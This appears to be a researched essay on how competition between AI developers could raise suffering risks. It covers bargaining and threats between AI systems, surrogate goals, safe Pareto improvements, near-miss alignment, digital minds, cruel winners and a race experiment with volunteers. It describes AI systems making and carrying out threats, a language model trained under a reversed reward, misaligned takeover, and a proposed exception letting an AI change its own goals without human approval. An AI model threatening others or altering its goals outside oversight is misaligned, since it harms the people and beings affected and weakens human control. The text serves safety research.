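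This part of the argument has the least evidence. Kidnappers exploit people's concern for others, and states have threatened to kill millions of civilians, but neither have threatened suffering on anything like the scale of an s-risk. Such a threat requires minds that can suffer, a threatener with vast resources, and a target that cares about those minds enough to make concessions for them. Clifton suggests case studies of hostage-taking, ransomware, extortion rackets and nuclear deterrence, but he is unsure how much they would reveal about advanced AI.

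### Why a threatener might have to act

Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than if the threatener had never made it. But a threatener that expects to succeed most of the time can still gain on average, even if some threats fail. This table uses the payoffs from Clifton's game and assumes that the threatener knows how likely the target is to give in and always keeps its word.

| Chance that the target gives in | Expected value of the threat | Share of threats carried out |
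|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.3 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 70% |
| 20% | −0.6 | No threats made |

Threats do the most harm when targets usually refuse to give in, but not often enough to deter threats. A developer that trained its AI system to give in 30% of the time instead of 90% would make each threat more likely to be carried out, and threats would still be worth making. Reducing the rate to 20% would stop them, but only if threateners knew. A threatener that mistakenly put the rate at 50% would still make the threat, and would have to carry it out 80% of the time.

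Both sides may also try to bind themselves at the same time. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that choose purely by expected consequences can end up in a commitment race. The game of Chicken models this if committing to a demand replaces racing. Each side loses 10 if both commit, while a side that commits alone gains 1 and the side that yields loses.

If B commits with probability p, A's expected payoff is (1 − p) − 10p from committing and −p from holding back. These are equal when p is 10%, so in the equilibrium where both sides randomize, each commits 10% of the time and they crash 1% of the time.

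If each side lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, each would commit only 1% of the time and they would crash once in 10,000 games. Each side's expected loss from crashes would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, so a worse disaster would do less harm on average. But this counts only harm that the players mind. If each lost 10 in a crash that also caused immense suffering to beings neither cared about, they would still crash 1% of the time.

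The equilibrium also requires each side to estimate correctly how likely the other is to commit. If each puts that chance at only 5%, committing seems worth 0.45 and holding back −0.05, so both commit and a crash is certain. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni drops the assumption that AI systems will be in equilibrium. In his model, an agent can choose not to learn what its rival has committed to. It might do this to show the rival that an early demand won't influence it, but the rival may also be choosing not to learn what the agent has committed to.

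For example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may learn that the demands are incompatible only after it is too late to change them. Each could have instructed its successor to back down in that case. But a rival that knew about the instruction could exploit it by demanding more, so each has some reason to leave it out.

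Openness between rivals doesn't clearly help. A state that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes building it. But openness can also give each side more reason to make an irreversible commitment. As Clifton points out, a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

Automating a military response can make it faster or more certain, but it can also make mistakes harder to correct. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet "Dead Hand", a Cold War system designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were unable to order one. It made retaliation more believable by removing much of the chance to reconsider. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one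 minute to override the system, but they trusted it. Neither case involved advanced AI or extortion.

### Whether more capable systems would avoid such traps

A highly capable AI system would presumably see these dangers at least as clearly as people do, and it might find better ways to respond to unfair demands. One proposal is to accept them only some of the time. For example, suppose two systems are dividing $10, and one considers $5 each fair while the other demands $6. If the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the other can expect slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than its fair share, however early it commits.

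This works well if the rival adjusts its demand to the policy it faces, which a rival that has already committed to its demand can't do. It also depends on both having the same idea of fairness. If each sincerely believes that it deserves $6, each thinks the other deserves only $4 and will accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 4/6, so they will fail to agree at least a third of the time.

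Opinion on this question is unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, relied on the idea that an agent can resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed method might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

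Torges argues that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis. Intelligence helps an agent predict the consequences of a deal, but it does not determine which of several fair-looking deals to choose. Two systems that disagree about this can try to agree on a rule for choosing, but each rule favours one side, so they have to bargain over the rule too. They may also start with different beliefs about how often threats are bluffs, and rationality alone does not determine which starting belief is correct.

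Torges argues that even a sensible system might reject an offer when the alternative was a devastating war. It might have committed itself to reject unfair offers so that others could not exploit it, or training might have unintentionally given it that disposition. The two sides could fight a small war and then return to negotiations, which is how many human wars end, but Torges notes that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might leave no opportunity for a second round.

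People with conflicting ideas of fairness manage to live together and settle most of their disputes in some way. More capable systems will probably do better than people in most negotiations, so Torges's argument is a reason to doubt that they will always succeed, but not to expect frequent disasters. The danger is greatest if AI systems become powerful before they become good at this kind of reasoning. Hammond and colleagues compare advanced AI to adults who can stop children from fighting but still get into conflicts themselves.

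### Agreeing before anyone knows who will benefit

Torges thinks that developers are better placed than their future AI systems to solve the problem, partly because they know less. Of the two formulas discussed earlier for dividing a gain of 100, one gives each side 50, and the other gives the larger developer 67 and the smaller one 33. A developer that already knows it will be the larger gets 17 more under the second formula, so it has a reason to insist on that one. If two developers have an equal chance of being the larger, each can expect 50 under either formula. They can then easily agree on one, and both gain by avoiding a later conflict.

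He adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the best possible share, and that negotiators who don't know exactly which deals are best have less reason to hold out for one. Some agreements of this kind would also largely enforce themselves, because a developer that secretly made its AI system incompatible with its rival's would increase its own risk of conflict, whereas secretly breaking a limit on development speed may give it an advantage.

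Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar case for some early deals about the world after AGI. Such deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so waiting for more information would make them impossible. But early deals can also lock in mistakes. The paper's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, recommends limiting how much of the future anyone can stake and allowing deals to be cancelled if they were clearly misconceived when made.

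Torges's proposal faces a more immediate difficulty. He expects coordination to be easiest when one developer is clearly ahead, because its rivals can see what it has built and adapt to it. In a close race, they may not be able to. Regulators could require every new system to show, perhaps in a sealed test environment, that it can bargain safely with existing ones. Torges warns that this might make the race worse, since the first developer to deploy would set the terms for everyone else.

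The argument also assumes that developers know how their choices will affect a system's bargaining years later. Torges admits that developers probably can't specify a system's beliefs or decision rules directly with current machine-learning methods. They would have to agree on, for example, training environments, rewards or instructions for human trainers, and hope that these produced compatible behaviour.

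### Giving threateners a harmless target

Some proposed safeguards would make failed threats less harmful rather than prevent disagreement. The simplest is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent truly values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

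For example, a developer that cares about digital minds could build an AI system that also objects strongly to anyone displaying a particular meaningless string of digits. The system would make the same concessions to prevent the display as it would to prevent the minds from suffering. If someone threatened to display the digits and the system didn't give in, the threatener would display them and nobody would suffer.

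Clifton applies the idea to the threat game. If the target gives in, it still loses 5 and the threatener gains 5, whichever goal is under threat. If the target's AI system refuses and the threat is carried out, the losses depend on the goal. The target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2 if the threat was against the true goal, while the target loses nothing and the threatener loses 1.9 if it was against the surrogate goal. The threatener therefore does at least as well by threatening the surrogate goal.

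With a 60% chance of surrender, the threatener can expect 2.24 from threatening the surrogate and 2.2 from threatening the true goal. The surrogate lowers the target's expected loss from 7 to 3. It also makes threats slightly more attractive, since the threatener now gains on average when the chance of surrender is above 27.5% instead of 28.6%. That drawback seems small compared with the benefit of making every failed threat harmless.

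However, the system has to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. If it gave in to threats against the surrogate only 50% of the time, the threatener could expect just 1.55 from them and would go back to threatening the true goal. The threatener would also do so if it suspected the surrogate was a trick. Outsiders will probably not be able to read an advanced AI system's goals easily, so convincing a suspicious rival might be difficult. Clifton mentions cryptographic proofs that could reveal the surrogate goal without revealing how the system would respond to a threat.

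A system might also adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, and then a third. Each would have to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so the target could end up giving away much more than it intended. A surrogate goal also does nothing to prevent successful extortion, because the target still loses 5 whenever it gives in.

### Making failed bargains less destructive

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea in 2022. In their setting, each party has a representative negotiate for it, without knowing how the representative will play. Before play starts, the parties can have their representatives play a different game, chosen so that the change cannot leave either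 party worse off. To choose it, the parties need only mild assumptions about how the representatives play, and they don't have to estimate how likely each result is.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. Under the proposed change, they don't have to agree on what is fair. Both make the same demands, but they agree that if the demands clash, each will try to take control without using the device.

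Agents may take more risks when failure is less harmful. Suppose both sides in the game of Chicken above agreed to soften a crash so that each got −1 instead of −10. If they still committed 10% of the time, each side's expected payoff would improve from −0.1 to −0.01. But committing would now be at least as good for each side as holding back, whatever its rival did. If both therefore always committed, each would get −1, which is worse than the original −0.1. Outsiders might still be much better off if the softer crash spared them.

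An agent might therefore want proof that its rival won't become greedier. DiGiovanni considers two standards. Under the first, the rival makes the same demands as it would if the agent had not taken part in the arrangement. Under the second, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the agent would not take part. Suppose the rival demands 60% whether or not the agent joins, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the agent would stay out. It meets the first standard but fails the second. Researchers have not settled which standard is necessary.

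DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé showed in 2024 that agents can have individual reasons to adopt such an arrangement under certain conditions. Macé and colleagues explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that the strategies guarantee each player an outcome at least as good as the trade it likes least. In the Chicken example, neither side would get less than the −1 it gets by yielding.

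The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The agents must make their commitments independently of each other, and each must be able to verify how the other would have behaved in situations that never arose. Each must also believe that a rival that stays out of the arrangement won't bargain harder against those who join. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three obstacles still under study in 2026: agents may raise their demands, stay out to look aggressive, or insist on different improvements. The last would bring back the original bargaining problem, though probably with less at stake.

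### Programs that can read each other

If AI systems can inspect each other's code, they may be able to solve some problems that people can't. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two programs are identical and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, each then gets −1. A player that submits a different program faces defection and gets −2 at best, so neither gains by changing its program, and the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

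This program is fragile, since a single extra space in the code would cause both sides to defect. Later researchers have designed more flexible ones. A rival also has to be sure that the code it reads controls what the other system does. Clifton imagines two robots that must each press a button, where one robot's program correctly outputs "cooperate" but its arm presses the button for "defect".

Program equilibrium is most useful when both sides agree on what cooperation means. In Chicken, or in a dispute over how to divide a prize, each side could submit a program that cooperates only on its own terms. Clifton suggests committing to carry out a threat only if the rival rejects a specified division of the prize. Each side's expected payoff in the original game is −0.1, so many divisions would be better for both. But if the two sides choose different divisions, the threats take effect.

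Conditional disclosure applies the same idea to secrets. A developer could use a program that reveals the developer's true strength only to a program that commits to revealing its own owner's strength in return and to not misusing the information. The two strong developers described earlier could not agree because each expected to win 65% of the time and valued fighting at 55. If each learned that the other was strong, both would see that the odds were even. Fighting would then be worth only 40 to each, so both would accept an equal split.

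Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike a person, might credibly commit to erasing a secret from its memory. That would help a company prove that it had made a breakthrough without disclosing the breakthrough itself. But this depends on reliable inspection, and the openness that makes an AI system's promises believable would also allow it to make believable threats.

### Whether rivals would install the safeguards

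A developer can use these safeguards without falling behind, which is a great advantage over limiting the pace of AI development. A surrogate goal protects the developer that installs it, even if its rivals do nothing except respond to it. Safe Pareto improvements are designed to benefit every participant without changing anyone's demands. DiGiovanni therefore expects AI systems to use them by default, but he is not confident enough to consider further work unnecessary.

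DiGiovanni worries most that developers or early AI systems will rule out surrogate goals by mistake. For instance, a company might take the sensible precaution against misalignment of forbidding its AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war had already killed everyone who could give approval, the system would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone. A cautious safety team might reasonably refuse, since the exception would let a powerful system alter its own goals in an emergency.

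A developer might also need to install a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If the system has already committed to its demands, a surrogate goal added later can look like an attempt to make those demands without risking anything. A company in a close race is more likely to miss the opportunity to install one in time, especially if its engineers have never heard of the problem. It may also expect to win outright and see no reason to prepare for negotiations with an equal.

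Nobody yet has a finished design to offer such a company. When the Center on Long-Term Risk published the agenda, one reader asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements would help. DiGiovanni's modest immediate plans are to test whether current AI models recommend irrevocable commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option of safe Pareto improvements open where this takes little effort.

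The research could also do harm. Clifton warned in 2020 that a better understanding of credible commitments might make threats more effective, and that naive uses of game theory may have made some Cold War strategy more dangerous. A developer could adopt the methods for making its AI system's commitments credible and ignore those, such as surrogate goals, for making failed threats harmless. Competition gives it some reason to do so, because credible commitments are immediately useful in ordinary business, while a surrogate goal is useful only if somebody makes a threat.

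## Other routes from racing to suffering, and the net effect

A race could also lead to suffering on a vast scale without anyone making a threat. A hurried developer might give its AI system values that are nearly right but contain a terrible mistake, create digital minds without checking whether they suffer, or hand enormous power to a cruel leader. Competition might also favour aggressive systems over peaceful ones. But a race could make some bad futures less likely, so its overall effect on s-risk is not obvious.

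### Values that are almost right

An AI that had learned most of what people value might fill the galaxy with creatures resembling humans, and might get something important wrong, whereas an AI that cared only about making paperclips would have little reason to create such creatures. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls the first case a near miss, because alignment falls just short of success.

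He gives two deliberately simple examples. In one, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it pursues whatever people would consider worst. In the other, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI gets the design slightly wrong and produces minds with severe depression or anxiety. The second future would contain much less suffering than the first, because the suffering would be a side effect rather than the goal.

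Sign errors do happen. In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that a change to their code had reversed the reward while they were training a language model on human ratings. The raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write it. The researchers were asleep and noticed the error only when training had finished.

Other mistakes would be harder to spot. Sotala and Gloor worry about an AI that learns values from the historical record and gives too much weight to those that excuse suffering. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain.

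Even a tiny chance of a reversed goal could matter, because the worst possible future contains much more suffering than a typical one. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. A one-in-a-million chance of the worst case would then double the expected total. Teaching an AI to care about suffering could therefore do more harm than good, although he has no firm view on whether it would.

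A race presumably leads to less work on alignment, which could make near misses more or less likely. Near misses are most likely somewhere between no alignment work, which would leave an AI nowhere near human values, and perfect work, which would make it share them fully. As an invented example, let e be the amount of alignment work, from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI ends up close to human values with probability e, and a serious flaw then survives with probability 1 − e. The chance of a near miss is e(1 − e), which peaks at 25% when e is 0.5. If racing cuts e from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance rises from 9% to 24%, but a cut from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers it from 25% to 16%.

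Nobody knows which side of the peak developers are on, and there is more than one kind of alignment work. A racing developer has good reason to keep teaching its AI what people want, because customers will pay for that, but it has less reason to keep looking for rare flaws. If it cuts only the search for flaws, near misses become more likely on either side of the peak. I suspect hurried companies would do this, but that is only a guess.

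Some protections would take little time. Sotala and Gloor recommend a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that developers never give an AI a complete description of human values. If its goal were reversed, the AI would lack the information to work out which futures people consider worse than death. They also suggest a modest fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails its safety checks. The fallback shouldn't be to reduce suffering, though, because rival systems could then exploit the AI by threatening to cause suffering.

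### Digital minds put to work

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an economy run by digital copies of human brains and pointed out that the happiest workers might not be the most productive. If anxious copies worked harder, employers under competitive pressure would make more of them. Sotala and Gloor raise the same concern about worker systems that a superintelligence might build for itself. Pain evolved as a way to steer animals, so it may be an efficient way to steer machines too. An AI might also run experiments on simulated people detailed enough to suffer, and delete them afterwards.

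Such workers might have little happiness to make up for their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that fear and anger trigger narrow, useful responses, while joy encourages people to play, which builds skills and friendships. A central controller might want workers that respond quickly to danger but have no need for them to form friendships.

Competition matters here because checking whether AI systems can suffer takes time. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a leading company has two rivals only a month behind. If that company stopped for a month to check, it would lose its whole lead. The blogger Scott Alexander made the general point in 2014 that when giving up something valuable brings an advantage, those who keep it tend to lose out to those who give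 it up.

There are good replies to this. Ben West argued in 2017 that people are mostly lazy, not evil, and that cruelty often disappears once a more efficient method is available. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and cell-grown meat might do the same for factory farming. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy. The philosopher Susan Schneider suggests that a superintelligence might not be conscious, since people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks and a superintelligence would have mastered nearly everything.

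But cruel methods can also be efficient. Farmers slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them raised in conditions chosen to increase output. As Sotala and Gloor point out, Hanson's optimism depends on productive lives also happening to be pleasant.

The greatest uncertainty is whether digital systems can suffer at all. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, few systems may be able to suffer, but if simple algorithms are enough, a large economy could contain astronomical numbers of sufferers. Developers have no accepted test for which is true, so even a developer with plenty of time might not know what to check for.

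It is also unclear how much racing is to blame. A race can remove only checks that developers would otherwise carry out, and *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists AI welfare among the areas that still receive too little work. Slower development could even mean more suffering in the short run. In Gan's model, developers under a common rule devote about twice the share of their compute to customers that racing developers do. If the systems serving customers suffered, there would be more of them under the common rule for the same total compute.

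More time would therefore help only if people used it to protect digital minds. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that an AI faithfully aligned with present-day values could make our neglect of some kinds of suffering permanent. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* considers the case for regulation and the objection that restrictions might delay the benefits of AI. If sentient systems turned out to be more capable, restrictions on creating them would have to bind every developer, as a speed limit on AI development would, because any exempt developer would gain an advantage.

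### A cruel or indifferent winner

Hitler, Stalin and Mao held power only until they died. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence might never lose power, and he might never die if he could upload his mind to a computer. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), describe this as both an existential risk and an s-risk, because nobody would be left to restrain him.

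They focus on manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People with these traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, partly because they want power more. They also tend to take more risks, so a project they led would be more likely to ignore warning signs. A race could reward that recklessness and leave boards and governments less time to notice and remove a dangerous leader. Researchers at Forethought added in 2025 that AI could make coups easier, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems no longer needs their cooperation.

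Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen problems such as war and corruption "fairly weak". Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and unstable politics or extreme ideologies may explain much of what those leaders did.

A winner who isn't a sadist might still want others to suffer because he thinks they deserve it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan said that humanity should create hell if it doesn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% held all three views. Many of these respondents might recoil from creating a hell if they had the power to do it, but a ruler with an obedient AI would need very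 few people to agree with him.

The essay concludes that the worst futures may come from AI that does what its owner wants. This complicates the case against racing, because a cruel winner won't get the future he wanted if the race makes alignment fail. Racing may therefore make it more likely that a reckless person wins, but less likely that he can control the AI.

Winners who are indifferent to suffering are probably a more common danger than cruel ones. Many decent people give no thought to whether insects or software might suffer. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann argues that even a low level of concern for suffering could achieve a lot if governments took everyone's views into account, since much suffering would be easy to avoid. A developer that won the race outright could ignore everyone else's views.

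Supporters of racing can reply that they want to win to keep such people from winning. Suppose a democracy has an 80% chance of beating a cruel regime if it races and a 60% chance if it slows down alone. Slowing down alone would double the regime's chance of winning, from 20% to 40%. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a rule that also binds the regime. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race may also undermine liberal democracy itself, in which case the winner might no longer be a democracy.

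### Selection for aggressive systems

If companies and governments copy whichever AI systems get the best results, competition could shape those systems in ways nobody intended. Sotala and Gloor cite an earlier paper in which Bostrom warned that technological progress and evolutionary forces might gradually eliminate everything worth caring about. In bargaining, systems willing to bully others might win more often and so be copied more.

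Selection favours aggression only up to a point, because aggressive systems clash when they meet each other. In the earlier game of Chicken, where each side loses 10 in a clash, aggressive and peaceful systems do equally well when 10% of systems are aggressive. Above that share, peaceful systems do better, and developers copy them instead.

If each side loses only 2 in a clash, half the systems end up aggressive and a quarter of meetings end in a clash. If each side loses 1 or less, all the systems end up aggressive. As with commitment races, harm to beings that neither side cares about does not deter aggression.

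Unlike evolution, developers can test for aggression, and customers may avoid an aggressive AI. Selection also needs many rounds to work, so it would have far more effect over decades of competition between several powers than in a short race. This danger therefore comes less from the race itself than from the competition that might follow. A race with a single winner would end the danger, but a shared rule on the speed of development wouldn't, unless it also limited how the systems could treat each other.

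### Whether a misaligned AI would cause less suffering

The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) is mainly concerned with how much suffering a powerful, badly aligned AI might go on to create. Without that concern, a person who cared only about reducing suffering might prefer a misaligned AI that killed everyone over a crowded future, since it would end human and animal suffering on Earth.

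In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik tried to compare a future with a rogue AI to one with an AI inspired by human values. He gave each made-up scores, with negative numbers for suffering.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker systems and other subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
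| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not scored |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not scored | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | not scored | −15 |
| Preserved and simulated nature | not scored | −3.2 |
| Ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not scored | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The rogue AI would cause more suffering through experiments because it lacks empathy. But the human-inspired AI would cause more suffering overall, mainly because people might want huge numbers of simulated worlds, such as violent games with conscious monsters, and some of these would contain terrible experiences.

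The totals are too close to show which AI would cause less suffering. If unforeseen ways to reduce suffering were worth 70 instead of 50, the human-inspired AI would score slightly better. Tomasik says the error bars are huge, and he discusses near misses separately from these scores. The comparison does show that extinction does not guarantee low suffering. Loss of control, one of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman attribute to a race, might therefore raise or lower future suffering. Two others, great-power war and weaker democracy, seem more likely to raise it.

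### Whether racing raises the total risk

A race might end with one dominant AI that has no rivals left to fight, whereas coordination might preserve several powers that could later come into conflict. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose racing gives a 40% chance of one misaligned power, with a 0.1% risk of an s-risk outcome, and a 60% chance of several powers, with a 1% risk. The total risk is 0.04% + 0.6% = 0.64%. If coordination changes those chances to 10% and 90%, the total becomes 0.01% + 0.9% = 0.91%. In this example, coordination makes an s-risk outcome more likely even though it makes a misaligned takeover much less likely.

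Coordination might also make several powers less dangerous to each other, by giving them time to agree on how their systems should bargain. Coordination lowers the total risk if it cuts the risk among several powers from 1% to below 0.7%. More generally, if a is the risk from a single power, b the risk from several powers after a race, and c the risk from several powers after coordination, then with the same chances as before, coordination is better when c is less than a/3 + 2b/3.

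Whether racing raises or lowers the risk of suffering therefore depends on how dangerous a single misaligned power is compared with several rivals. If the two are equally dangerous, any reduction in conflict is enough to favour coordination. If near misses raise the risk from a single power to 2%, the total risk is 1.4% with racing and 1.1% with coordination, even without any reduction in conflict.

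The figure for a single power may be too low. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Baumann notes that even if one power eventually dominates, earlier rivals will have shaped it, and it might, for instance, inherit a habit of carrying out threats. He also describes a danger from several powers that never fight. If defence is much easier than attack, perhaps because the powers are in distant galaxies, none can stop another from causing suffering within its own territory.

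The example also leaves out the possibility of a joint project. Suppose coordination gives a 10% chance of a misaligned power, a 50% chance of several powers and a 40% chance of one well-aligned project with a risk of 0.2%. The total risk is then 0.59%, slightly below the figure for racing, even though the risk with several powers is unchanged.

Extra time also helps people who would use AI badly. If 5 percentage points of probability in the original coordination case shifted from several powers to a cruel regime that caught up during the delay, and that regime had a 10% chance of causing an s-risk, this alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the total s-risk. The risk among several powers would then have to fall to about 0.15% for coordination to carry less s-risk than racing. If the regime were just as likely to win a race, most of this difference would disappear. Extra time could also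 help defend against such people. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests for malevolent traits that candidates for high office can't cheat, which would probably take years.

Most writers on s-risks still favour less racing. Sotala and Gloor expect measures against arms races to also reduce s-risks, because they let people with different values shape the future together. Tomasik, in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on arms races, thinks that going slower could reduce suffering, and that a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to compromise. These judgements are reasonable but rest on argument alone.

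Someone who accepts the unfavourable figures may still not want a race. In the original example, racing lowers the chance of an s-risk by 0.27 percentage points and raises the chance of a misaligned takeover by 30. If such a takeover kills everyone, racing is preferable only if an s-risk outcome is more than about 110 times as bad as extinction. Some people think it is, and Sotala and Gloor advise them to look for measures that people with other values can also support. Halving the risk among several powers, from 1% to 0.5%, would lower the total chance of an s-risk from 0.64% to 0.34% in a race and from 0.91% to 0.46% under coordination. Either reduction is larger than the difference between racing and coordinating.

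## Experiments with people, language models and war games

Much of the case against racing depends on how rivals behave, such as whether they respond to one unsafe step with another, and on whether AI systems would threaten each other. Researchers have tested some of these behaviors with paid volunteers, language models and officials playing roles. No experiment tests suffering risks directly.

### A race between paid volunteers

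Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people act as rival technology companies in an online experiment, published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han also led the evolutionary studies of AI races described earlier.

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A safe move took a player's company forward by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe move and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6. The race had a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

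Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had made unsafe moves in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the small earnings from each round.

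This table gives a player's expected points in an average race if both players stick to one kind of move.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form a Stag Hunt. They would form a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 51%, and no group was in that range.

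But players could mix safe and unsafe moves, and a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race, that one move brings a setback risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%. It raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99, so players in every group had a strong incentive to make an unsafe move.

### How people played

Of the 471 people who signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, 340 finished. They were in their late twenties on average, and 44% of those in the main analysis were from South Africa. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, and winning the race was worth another £2. They did not answer to a board, staff or regulator, and their choices could not hurt anyone outside the game.

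After the first round, unsafe moves made up 56% of choices whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. The data also did not support their prediction that a person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people in the other groups had played. Unsafe moves made up 64% of that group's choices, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. However, 69% of the group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels are not statistically significant. In Han's earlier models, developers switch from careless to careful once the risk passes a threshold, but the volunteers showed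 no such sharp change.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. In a simple regression, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were 2.4 times as high after the rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. A player who would choose an unsafe move 45% of the time after the rival's safe move would choose one 66% of the time after an unsafe move.

This is the study's firmest result, though the size of the effect is uncertain. After a player's own safe move, the ratio is about 1.9 in the main analysis. In a second analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, it is 1.3 and just short of statistical significance. The lower figure may understate the copying, because earlier copying contributes to a pair's baseline.

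The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe play. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 34% higher for each step a player was behind. This result is barely significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move. By contrast, after a player's own unsafe move, the estimate is that players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again.

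Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who like them will often be in the lead, which could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they describe them as exploratory. A new experiment could settle whether being behind makes people gamble by giving some players a random head start.

Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. It would need a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize. Earlier laboratory contests, which the paper reviews, give better evidence of this. People in them often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when more of the reward went to the winner, though the effect depended on details such as whether a player had won before. That fits the assumption in most formal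 models that the gap between winning and losing drives the race.

### What the fitted model adds

To interpret the results, Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always choose safe, always choose unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival, and start unsafe and then copy the rival. Players tend to switch to whatever earns more. When that tendency is strong, the most common strategy is always choosing unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, starting unsafe and then copying at 60%, and starting safe and then copying at 90%.

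The last result occurs because a player can expect more points from coming second than from winning. Suppose one player starts safe and then copies an opponent who always plays unsafe. After nine rounds, the copier is half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points. The winner has 118.4 points but a 90% chance of losing them, so the winner's expected score is only 11.8.

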